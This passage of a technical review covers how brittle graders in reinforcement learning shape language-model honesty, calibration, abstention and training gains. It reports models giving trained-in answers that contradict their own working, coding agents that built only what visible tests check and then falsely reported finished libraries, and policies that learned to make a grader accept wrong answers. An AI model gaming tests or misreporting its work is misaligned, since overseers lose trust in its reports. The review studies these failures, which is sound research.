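| Right or wrong, plus calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Right-or-wrong training reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA and increased it elsewhere. In a run on mathematics problems, the error likewise fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on other subjects.

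The model's calibration error seems to have fallen on HotpotQA only because its accuracy rose towards the level of confidence it claimed. After training, its accuracy of 63% and its calibration error of 0.37 add up to 100%, which is what we would see if it claimed complete certainty every time. The same is true on the other tests. Before training, the sums were about 93%, so the model seems to have gone from claiming about 93% confidence to claiming nearly 100%. However, the model never had to state its confidence during training, so the confidence it states when asked may reflect habit more than any learned overclaiming.

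To train calibration directly, Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - (q - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}])^2$$

where the indicator is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, and only 0.20 if it claims 100%. Its best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true chances. In the experiment, this cost about one point of accuracy on HotpotQA.

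With a brittle grader, however, "correct" in this formula means "accepted". If the grader rejects 14% of correct answers, a model that is certain of its answer maximizes its expected reward by reporting 86% confidence. That would be an honest prediction of its grade, but it would understate the chance that its answer is true. Damani and colleagues used exact match to determine correctness on HotpotQA, so a calibration error of 0.03 there doesn't rule out this kind of understatement.

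### Penalties don't always set the intended threshold

A penalty for wrong answers sets a clear confidence threshold for a perfectly rational test taker, but the training method can change that threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, tried to train one model to follow any threshold the user states. An earlier team had tried this with GRPO, but their model behaved much the same at every threshold.

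He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with four wrong answers and four refusals, a penalty of 1 per wrong answer gives the wrong answers an advantage of −1 and the refusals +1. A penalty of 9 gives the same advantages, because the standard deviation is also nine times larger. The size of the penalty can affect the advantages only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare in their training runs.

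They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds so that large penalties wouldn't make training unstable. After these changes, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-4B's refusal rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did respond to the user's instruction, but 81% is well short of the 90% requested.

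Penalties can also make a model stop answering almost completely. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything lost points on average. The model had to begin each response by choosing between answering and refusing. On 500 questions that it could answer reliably, its median probability of choosing to answer fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

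The penalties on hard questions had also discouraged the model from answering easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model continued to answer the easy ones. Once a model has almost stopped answering, it has few chances to earn reward for a correct answer, so recovery is slow. The KL penalty doesn't help much, because its pull towards the starting model fades along with the reward signal. In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed in the same way and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

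Che and colleagues also show that, under GRPO, the threshold can move to 50% regardless of the penalty. When a policy rarely answers, a group of eight usually contains at most one answer. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, so training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A developer who set the penalty at 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, would then be training the policy to answer even when it is only 60% sure.

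Their remedy is to have the model answer every question during training and learn to report its confidence, much as Damani and colleagues do. The developer then withholds low-confidence answers when people use the model. With the small model, this raised the share of questions it answered, its accuracy and its calibration. However, the confidence came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, not from anything it wrote to the user.

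These collapses don't mean that penalties usually fail. Che and colleagues built their question mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and they didn't test refusals written in ordinary prose. The trained model in *TruthRL* still answered most questions when given web pages. A developer can also give partial credit for declining. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.25 and a wrong answer scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 25% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

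Some companies train directly for honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 mentions training environments that test whether the model is honest when it doesn't know an answer. Experiments that reward only correctness may therefore overstate how much commercial models guess.

### A brittle grader can teach a model to stay silent

All the guessing described so far can happen even if the grader never rejects a correct answer. With right-or-wrong rewards, such rejections don't change whether guessing is worthwhile, because an answer with even a small chance of acceptance has a higher expected reward than not answering, which always earns zero.

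The picture changes once wrong answers carry a penalty, because the grader then also penalises the correct answers it rejects. If it rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{c}{(1+c)(1-f)}$$

With a penalty of 1 and a grader that rejects 14% of correct answers, the confidence threshold for answering rises from 50% to 58%. If the grader rejects more than half of correct answers, the threshold is above 100%, and even a policy that is certain of its answer does best by saying "I don't know". With a penalty of 3, this happens once the grader rejects more than a quarter of them. The rule-based checkers in the audit by Huang and colleagues rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers to general science questions, so these cases are realistic.

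Few studies change only the grader and then measure honesty, but Wei and colleagues made one such comparison. They repeated their training on CRAG with a penalty of 1, replacing the model grader with a simple rule-based one. The new model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly, compared with 19.4% with the model grader. But its truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, was −3.6. It must therefore have answered almost nothing correctly and declined about 96% of the questions. Before training, the same model had answered 48.8% correctly.

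The starting figures help explain this result. Before training, the model gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones, so with an accurate grader, answering earned a small positive reward on average. A checker that rejected more than about 6% of the correct answers would have made that average negative, and most rule-based checkers reject far more than that when answers are written in words. Che and colleagues predict that a model may then gradually come to refuse everything. But a negative average doesn't always lead to this. Without web pages, a Qwen model in *TruthRL* started with 48.1% wrong answers and 30.6% correct ones, and it still answered 24.9% of questions correctly after training with the model grader.

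This is the most direct evidence that brittleness itself affects honesty, and the effect is the opposite of bluffing. A model that says "I don't know" when it does know misrepresents its own knowledge. This is less harmful than inventing a medical fact, but a developer who looked only at the rate of wrong answers would mistake it for a success. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, and a policy might avoid the problem where it can easily learn which forms of an answer the grader accepts.

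### Writing 48 after working out 24

Wrong references create a more direct conflict between the answer a model works out and the answer it gives. Anthropic describes a geometry problem from Claude Opus 4.6's training in which the correct area of a triangle was 24 cm². The reference answer was 48, so the model received more reward for answering 48.

In the published transcript, the model repeatedly calculates 24 and then writes 48. It notes the mistake ("I keep writing 48 by accident"), tries to correct it and fails, and at one point suggests that a demon has possessed it. The final response derives 24 in one line and gives 48 as the boxed answer in the next. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and reports that it often occurred on problems where the training label was wrong.

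A grader that checks only the final answer can easily train a model to give answers that contradict its own reasoning. Suppose one sample derives 24 and answers 24, while another derives 24 and answers 48. If the reference answer is wrongly listed as 48, only the second sample is rewarded, and training makes that whole response more probable, including the jump from 24 to 48. An ordinary false negative wouldn't have this effect. If the reference were 24 and the grader rejected "24 cm²" because of the units, a correct answer would go unrewarded, but the model wouldn't be rewarded for answering 48.

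Anthropic's researchers also traced the answer to an internal feature, a pattern of activity they labelled "say 48", which was already active while the model was processing the problem. They then used a second method, which translates a model's internal activity into words, and the resulting text described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results fit the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer and that this memory competed with its reasoning.

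The evidence that wrong labels cause thrashing is suggestive but limited. Anthropic doesn't report what share of thrashing cases had wrong labels, or what share of problems with wrong labels led to thrashing. The internal analysis covers one transcript. A stronger test would train one copy of a model with correct labels and another with incorrect labels, then compare how often each contradicts its own working.

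It's also debatable whether thrashing is dishonest. The model states the conflict openly, and anyone who reads the full final response can see 24 change to 48. The model looks more like a person who can't stop typing an old password than one trying to deceive. But a user who read only the boxed answer would get one that the model had just worked out to be false. Anthropic didn't observe this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

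A model could also learn to resolve the conflict less visibly, by adjusting its reasoning until it leads to 48. The response would then look consistent, and the error would be much harder to find. Both kinds of response earn full marks, so the reward doesn't favor the one that shows the conflict. Counting cases of thrashing can't show how often this happens.

Thrashing also occurs in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, though less often. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of findings from that model's system card, gives an estimated rate of about 0.01% of transcripts. This is roughly 70% lower than for Opus 4.6, which would put the Opus 4.6 rate at around 0.03%. In one case, the model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" although it had worked out that the answer was either 405 or 810. In another, it kept typing the wrong variable name in a program. The model usually recovered, but sometimes gave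 up and returned an empty answer. The summary doesn't mention training labels, so these cases don't add to the evidence that wrong references cause thrashing.

### Working out what the grader wants

A policy trained on many tasks whose hidden tests require names or wording that the task never states might learn to guess what the test checks before considering what the user requested. If it carried that habit into ordinary work, it might deliver something that merely passes a check and describe it as the finished job.

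In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) observed something close to that last step. They gave a coding agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI, a working data table written for one web framework and asked it to rebuild the table for another. The instructions required a library of reusable parts and explicitly ruled out a single demonstration program. They ran the task 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5.

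In six runs, the agents had no access to the researchers' 222 tests. They delivered genuine but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests.

Ma and colleagues then examined four features, such as sorting and selecting rows, to see whether the demonstration program used the library. In 7 of the 12 runs, the library lacked at least one feature, or the agent had written a second copy of it in the demonstration and left the library's version unused. To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries. In one GPT run, disabling the code for resizing columns changed none of the 29 test results for that feature. In a Claude run whose demonstration did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

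Some of the agents' notes refer directly to the tests. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four features. But a Claude agent that wanted to "check what the tests expect to understand the minimum implementation needed" wrote a library, and its demonstration used that library for all four features. Programmers normally think about tests, so this reasoning isn't enough to show that an agent is being dishonest or ignoring the user.

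The agents' final reports are more troubling. One GPT agent said it had built standalone table components, including sorting, selection and resizing, and that all 222 tests had passed. It had actually written a single 1,758-line file and no library, and its official score was 221. Another said its component library was complete, although it lacked three of the four features. These reports are false or misleading, and the test score couldn't reveal that because the tests ran only against the demonstration.

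Reference-answer brittleness didn't cause this behaviour within the experiment, because a correct version of the table would have passed all the tests. Work that didn't meet the request also passed, which is closer to a false positive. GPT-5.5 left features missing or unused in five of its six runs with test access, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two of six. In the one GPT-5.5 run without the problem, the agent never ran the tests.

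Ma and colleagues tested finished products on a single task and did no training, and they leave open whether the behaviour comes from the models' training or from something else. Years of rewards for passing tests could have encouraged it, but those tests could have been fair, loose or brittle. Brittle tests do create a stronger incentive to learn how the grader works, because a policy can pass a fair test just by doing what the user asked. These runs can't establish whether that incentive is strong enough to change how a model behaves or how truthfully it reports its work.

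## How much does better equivalence checking help?

In mathematics experiments by Xu et al. and Huang et al., having a small model re-examine the answers that a rule-based checker rejected raised average scores by two to three percentage points. This lengthened training by 6% to 26%. Faster remedies prevent fewer rejections or narrow what the policy trains on. Graders that are more accurate in tests have mostly added little to the gains from the first small model, except where the answers are written in words.

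### Cleaning up the text

The remedy that needs the least computing time is to add more normalisation rules, which take almost none. A line or two of code can remove a plus sign before ∞ or "N=" in front of an answer. Xin traced most of Math-Verify's failures to spaces and punctuation, so a developer should probably start with rules for those.

But each new rule may also make two different answers look equal. Xu and colleagues include "3,14" as another way to write 3.14, which it is in much of Europe, but it could also be a list of two numbers. Sorting the items in a list lets a checker match the same solutions in a different order, but it would also match the point (2, 5) with the point (5, 2). The right choice depends on the question, but most rule-based checkers are given only the two answers.

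Rule-based checkers also still reject many correct answers. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, matching the correct answers that Math-Verify rejected to the reference often required mathematical reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained one model with each of two rule-based checkers, Prime Verifier and Math-Verify. In both runs, the model learned more slowly and performed worse at the end than in a run where a small model rechecked the rejected answers.

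### Making answers easier to compare

A developer can also tell the policy how to write its answer. Asking for the answer in a box helps the checker find it, and asking for radians or lowest terms specifies a form that the policy would otherwise choose for itself. Policies learn such conventions readily. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to box their answers because Math-Verify gave them no credit otherwise.

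Su and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding a rigid format can hinder exploration, especially when training starts from a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. They asked only that the policy put its answer in the last line, and used a model to compare that answer with the reference.

Another option is to change the problems. In 2025, the developers of DAPO, an open-source system for reinforcement learning, rewrote mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer is (3 + √5)/2, the rewritten problem states that the answer has the form (a + √b)/c and asks for a + b + c, which is 10. The checker then only has to compare integers.

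Converting the answer to a single integer removes most false negatives caused by notation, but it can introduce other errors. Suppose the problem asks for a + b + c, where the answer is (a + √b)/c. The correct answer (3 + √5)/2 gives 10, but the equal expression (6 + √20)/4 gives 30, so the problem also has to require the simplest form. A policy that wrongly arrives at (2 + √6)/2 also gets 10 and earns full reward.

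Developers can also leave out problems whose answers are hard to check. To measure what might be lost by doing so, Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection whose answers are mostly numbers or other simple forms. They trained two more copies on 5,000 Big-Math problems known to cause false negatives. Prime Verifier graded all four runs.

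On HardVerify-Math, a test of 250 questions with hard-to-check answers, the models trained on easily checked problems scored 53.0% and 55.8%. Those trained on harder-to-check problems scored 58.6% and 62.7%, even though the grader often rejected their correct answers. On three ordinary mathematics tests, the choice of training problems made no consistent difference. The easily checked set lowered one model's average by 1.6 points and raised the other's by about the same amount.

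The two sets differ in more than the form of their answers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selection. Half of the HardVerify-Math questions come from Big-Math, which gives models trained on Big-Math an advantage. Even so, a policy trained only on problems with numerical answers gets no practice at giving a set of solutions or a conclusion in words, and a benchmark made up only of numerical problems wouldn't reveal that gap.

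### Rules first, then a small model

A two-stage grader keeps the difficult problems and spends computing time only on doubtful answers. Suppose the reference is π/4 and the policy writes 45°. The grader works as follows:

1. A program extracts the final answer, 45°, from the response.
2. A rule-based checker compares it with π/4. If they match, the sample gets a reward of 1 and the process ends. Here they don't.
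3. A small language model reads the two answers, and in some versions the question, and decides whether they are equivalent.
4. The sample gets 1 if the model accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Running the rules first saves time and prevents mistakes, because small models sometimes reject obvious matches. When Huang and colleagues tested a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters as the only grader, it accepted 72% to 78% of correct answers, compared with 88% to 95% for the rules alone.

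TinyV, the second-stage grader of Xu and colleagues, also has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on rejected answers that two larger models had already labelled correct or wrong. They also had a 72-billion-parameter model generate more equivalent answers, with different notation or rounding, and had language models check those. Of the resulting 638,000 examples, they used a balanced set of 159,000.

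TinyV outputs a single word, "True" or "False", so it lengthened each training step by only 6%. A version that explained its reasoning before answering produced policies of about the same quality, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

With TinyV, scores on HardVerify-Math rose from 58.6% to 68.7% for one model and from 62.7% to 69.1% for the other. Scores on the other three tests changed little on average, though a few fell by about one point.

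Huang and colleagues used Hugging Face's Math-Verify library for the first stage and the DeepSeek model, with no extra training, for the second. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from DeepScaleR. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with rules alone, and to 57.3% with the two-stage grader. Rules alone therefore produced 14 of the 16 points of improvement. Training with the two-stage grader took 25.7% longer, probably because the DeepSeek model writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

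A second check helped even on DeepScaleR, the collection Xu and colleagues had chosen because its answers are easy to verify. The advantage also persisted as training continued, which is some evidence against the view that false negatives only delay learning. But Huang and colleagues compared the best result from each run and reported one run per grader, so a difference of two points is uncertain. The largest gain, from 15.3% to 20.4%, was on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems.

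### Why a second look can reward wrong answers

The second model never sees an answer that the rules have accepted. It can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance, so the combined grader accepts everything the rules accept and possibly more. Suppose the rules reject a share f of correct answers and accept a share g of wrong ones. If the model accepts a share s of the correct answers it sees and a share e of the wrong ones, the combined error rates are

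$$\text{false-negative rate} = f(1-s), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = g + (1-g)\,e$$

The second stage can only reduce the number of correct answers rejected and increase the number of wrong answers accepted. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it raised the share of correct answers accepted from 92.9% to 95.7%, averaged over four sets of problems, but it also raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 0.5% to 2.0%. On Skywork-OR1, the set whose answers the rules handled worst, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

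Those responses came from a strong model, which gives few wrong answers. A weaker policy gives the second grader many more chances to accept one. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones, and the model accepts half of the correct answers it sees and 3% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 samples, it would add these rewards:

| Policy | Correct answers newly rewarded | Wrong answers newly rewarded |
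|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 40 | 6 |
| Right 10% of the time | 5 | 27 |

For the weaker policy, most of the added rewards go to wrong answers. The second stage can still be worthwhile, because J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, rises from 0.90 to 0.92 in both cases. If the errors are random, that should speed up learning slightly. But on a problem whose answers the rules already grade perfectly, J falls from 1 to 0.97, so the second stage can only do harm. A developer could avoid this by using it only for types of answer that the rules often get wrong.

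Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false-positive rate. The higher test scores suggest the trade was worth making in those runs, but they don't show by how much, or whether it would be worth making with a weaker policy.

### Does a more accurate grader train a better policy?

Large models make good graders but are expensive to run. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o grade a test set of 6,122 responses. At that price, grading all 8,192 samples in each of Huang and colleagues' training steps would cost about $17.50 per step, or more than $12,000 over 700 steps. A two-stage grader would cost less because it sends the model only the answers that its first stage rejects. Chen and colleagues instead trained smaller models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to decide whether a response matches its reference.

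On mathematics questions, the xVerify models highlighted in their paper judged 94.6% to 96.4% of responses correctly, compared with 86.7% for Math-Verify and 95.8% for GPT-4o. Across all questions, the gap between xVerify and Math-Verify is much larger, at about 97% to 66%. But those questions include tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, which Math-Verify wasn't built to grade.

xVerify's advantage over Math-Verify nearly disappeared when they were used to provide the reward for training. Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify improved on training with Math-Verify by only 0.8 points, which could be chance.

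Results on the test set probably overstate how much a policy in training would benefit. The set contains responses from 15 models to eight styles of prompt, half of which don't specify how to state the final answer. Chen and colleagues also added artificial variants, including equivalent rewrites by GPT-4o. A policy in training sees one style of prompt and can learn which forms earn reward, so the rules fail less often on its answers than on this mixture.

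The labels are also somewhat strict. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to require an exact string match for short answers such as names, places and dates, so they would mark "NYC" wrong if the reference is "New York City". A grader that agrees with 97% of such labels could still reject correct answers.

Huang and colleagues compared several second-stage graders more directly, including their own fine-tuned version of the small DeepSeek model and General-Verifier, a newer 1.5-billion-parameter grader trained on answers from many subjects. The table shows how each combined grader did on a fixed set of responses, and the policy's average score on the six mathematics tests after training with that grader.

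| Training problems | Grader | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Rules only | 93.5% | 99.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepScaleR | Rules, then untuned model | 96.8% | 98.6% | 57.3% |
| DeepScaleR | Rules, then fine-tuned model | 97.3% | 98.3% | 55.6% |
| DeepScaleR | Rules, then General-Verifier | 98.7% | 99.4% | 57.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Rules only | 87.7% | 98.8% | 58.7% |
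| Skywork-OR1 | Rules, then fine-tuned model | 93.3% | 95.9% | 55.5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Rules, then General-Verifier | 97.6% | 98.0% | 60.6% |

Fine-tuning helped the DeepSeek model recognise more correct answers, but the policy trained with the fine-tuned grader was worse than the one trained with the untuned version. On Skywork-OR1, the fine-tuned grader did worse than having no second stage. Huang and colleagues found that the policy had learned to make the fine-tuned grader accept wrong answers in both runs that used it. General-Verifier was the most accurate in both sets of tests, but on DeepScaleR the policy trained with it was no better than the one trained with the untuned model.

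Huang and colleagues detected the problem by having GPT-4o grade 1,000 samples at intervals during training and comparing its verdicts with the rewards. A separate check of this kind is necessary because, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, developers cannot in general detect wrongly accepted answers from what they observe during ordinary training. They propose a correction based on auditing a portion of the responses.

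When Huang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model as the second stage, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. The policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.3% for one trained with rules alone. This 6.4-point difference is much larger than the 0.8 points that Gupta and Joshi report, but it comes from a single test, and the untuned DeepSeek model had already scored 20.4% on it.

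A grader's accuracy on fixed responses may work best as a minimum requirement. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Yan and colleagues in which graders that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that minimum, the kinds of wrong answer a grader accepts may matter more than another point or two of accuracy.

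### Larger gains when answers are written in words

A better grader has more errors to correct on general science questions, where Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct answers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on such questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It scored 41.4% with rules alone and 45.0% with General-Verifier as a second stage, a difference of about seven questions.

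Su and colleagues replaced the rules altogether with a 7-billion-parameter grader, which they trained on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. They took questions from a collection of 638,000 Chinese college-level exam questions, in subjects from medicine to law, and removed the answer options so that the policy had to write its own answer.

This grader can give a yes-or-no verdict or a score between 0 and 1. The score comes from the probabilities that the grader assigns to its two possible outputs, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

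$$r = \frac{P(1)}{P(0) + P(1)}$$

If the grader gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Su and colleagues compared both kinds of reward with exact matching, using GRPO and two other training methods. The table shows accuracy on 6,000 separate questions. The model scored 15.0% before training.

| Training method | Exact match | Trained grader, yes or no | Trained grader, score from 0 to 1 |
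|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 25.0% | 30.3% |

With yes-or-no rewards, the trained grader added 1.8 to 3.1 points, similar to the gains in mathematics. Switching to graded scores added another 1.9 to 5.3 points. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from this switch rather than from recognising more correct answers. One likely reason is that graded scores can rank samples that would all have received the same yes-or-no reward.

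Graded scores also make training more sensitive to the grader's confidence. When an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the scores, REINFORCE training lowered accuracy to 10.9%. Su and colleagues suggest that such models can assign low probabilities to correct responses even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right.

The 7-billion-parameter grader was trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, which also graded the final test, so a policy could have gained points by learning what that model accepts. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 500. But the gains over exact matching were smaller on outside tests, averaging 1.0 point on five mathematics tests and 2.3 points on three general ones.

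The policy trained with exact matching also got worse with more training data. Its accuracy fell from 26.2% with 20,000 questions to 16.9% with 100,000, while accuracy with the trained grader rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. If false negatives only slowed learning, the exact-match policy should have improved too. Su and colleagues don't establish why it declined, but the result suggests that more training can't make up for a poor grader when answers are free text.

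### Adjusting the updates instead of the verdicts

Cai and colleagues leave the rule-based checker's individual verdicts alone and correct for how often they are wrong. Let r be the reward a response deserves, either 0 or 1, and r̃ the reward it gets. If the grader rejects a share f of correct responses and accepts a share g of wrong ones, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = g + (1 - f - g)\,r$$

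Solving for r gives what Cai and colleagues call the backward correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - g}{1 - f - g}$$

With f at 0.2 and g at 0.05, an accepted response gets a reward of about 1.27 and a rejected one about −0.07. Correct responses then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. Because the correction divides by J, a poor grader makes the corrected rewards very large. At J = 0.1, every mistaken verdict counts ten times as much.

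A second version, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate and changes the weight of each response in the update. For example, if accepted responses get a weight of f and rejected ones get f − 1, the average weight is zero for correct responses and −J for wrong ones, so training discourages wrong responses overall. Cai and colleagues report that this version learns faster than the backward one and stays stable when errors are more frequent.

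The checker's false-negative rate, f, is the share of correct answers it rejects. It can be estimated during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 320 of 1,000 answers and rejects 680. If the model rechecks 68 of the rejected answers and finds 8 correct, then about 80 of the 680 are probably correct. If all 320 accepted answers are also correct, the checker has rejected about 80 of 400 correct answers, so f is about 20%.

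Both corrections assume that every correct response has the same chance of rejection. A real checker may always accept 1/3 but always reject 12/36. The backward correction then gives 1.27 to each response that writes 1/3 and −0.07 to each that writes 12/36, so it pushes the policy harder towards the accepted form and never rewards the other. A two-stage grader would reward 12/36 whenever the second model recognised it as correct.

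The forward correction can still help when the assumption doesn't hold exactly. According to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 31.2 in an experiment where false negatives depended on the answer's format, compared with 20.4 without a correction. With real graders, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, about as much as a two-stage grader did. The correction needs only a tenth as many calls to the second model, but TinyV adds just 6% to training time even when it checks every rejection. Making fewer calls matters more if the second model is large and expensive.

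*Noise-corrected GRPO*, by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), applies a similar correction to reward models, estimating their error rates from labelled examples. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. That study had more errors to correct, since one of the reward models rejected 39% of correct responses.

Neither the corrections nor a better equivalence check can repair a wrong reference. When Zhu and Kang trained on a model's own wrong answers, the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that only rechecking the references worked.

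## Do rubrics remove the dependence on one answer?

Rubrics only partly remove the dependence on one answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a response can satisfy them without resembling the reference answer. But developers often have a model write the rubric from a reference, and some criteria then require that answer's method or figures. In the most direct test, policies trained with rubrics written without references performed worse. Rubric grading is also prone to the opposite error, because graders often give credit for content that a response doesn't contain.

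### How a rubric produces a score

Suppose a healthy adult strained their lower back three days ago and asks what to do. The stored answer recommends walking and ibuprofen, and lists the warning signs that need urgent care. A developer might grade responses with this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises staying active instead of resting in bed | 5 |
| Names warning signs that need urgent care, such as numbness around the groin | 5 |
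| Suggests a suitable way to relieve the pain | 3 |
| Explains that most strains improve within a few weeks | 2 |
| Recommends an immediate scan | −4 |

A model grader decides whether the response meets each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a free software package for rubric grading, then calculate the score as

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

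where w_i is the weight of criterion i, and v_i is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The total below the line includes only positive weights, so a penalty lowers the score without changing the maximum. The clip keeps the score between 0 and 1.

One response recommends daily walks and ibuprofen. Another recommends carrying on with normal tasks and using a heat pack. Both list the warning signs, and both earn 13 of 15 points, or 0.87, although only the first resembles the stored answer. If either had recommended an immediate scan, its score would have fallen to 0.60.

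A good model grader given only the reference answer might also have accepted both responses, but the rubric lets the developer decide in advance whether the heat pack matters instead of leaving that to the grader.

### Do rubrics train better models than references?

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. They used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In one version, the grader judged each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

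They compared this with two simpler graders, which also scored responses from 1 to 10. One saw only the question and the response, while the other also saw the reference answer. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, the rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the model whose grader saw no reference answer. Its advantage over the model whose grader saw the reference answer was small.

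In a further experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare doctors' rubrics with models' rubrics on the same questions.

| What guided the grader in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

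The reference added 7.8 points when the grader read it directly and 3.9 when a model used it to write the rubric. Grading with a rubric written without the reference did no better than grading against the reference alone. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than grading against the reference, but the difference was 0.3 points. A run elsewhere in the paper with almost the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2%, so differences of about a point mean little.

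The loss from leaving out the reference also depends on which model writes the rubric. In a separate comparison without references, rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini led to a score of 32.4%, and rubrics from GPT-4o led to 34.2%. Using GPT-4o instead of o3-mini therefore recovered about half of the loss. Current models have far more medical knowledge than either, so adding a reference may now help less.

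HealthBench probably favours rubric training, because its scores come from rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was also the grader in both training and testing, so a policy could have gained by learning which answers that grader scores highly. But on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, the rubric-trained model also scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than the model trained without a guide.

### One benchmark drives the average

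Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, made the same kind of comparison on a wider range of subjects. They had a model turn web documents into 101,847 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 criteria. They then trained Qwen3-4B on these questions with four kinds of reward and tested it on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length, format and keywords.

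| What guided the grader | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of all seven | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| One general rubric | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Rubric for each question | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Across all seven benchmarks, the question-specific rubrics beat the reference answers by 6.4 points. Without IFEval, the gap was 0.1 points, and a single list of general criteria such as accuracy and clarity did slightly better than either. On the four benchmarks not shown, which cover knowledge, mathematics and code, the question-specific rubrics came first or tied for first. Most of those margins were small, but the reference-trained model was about five points behind on one coding test.

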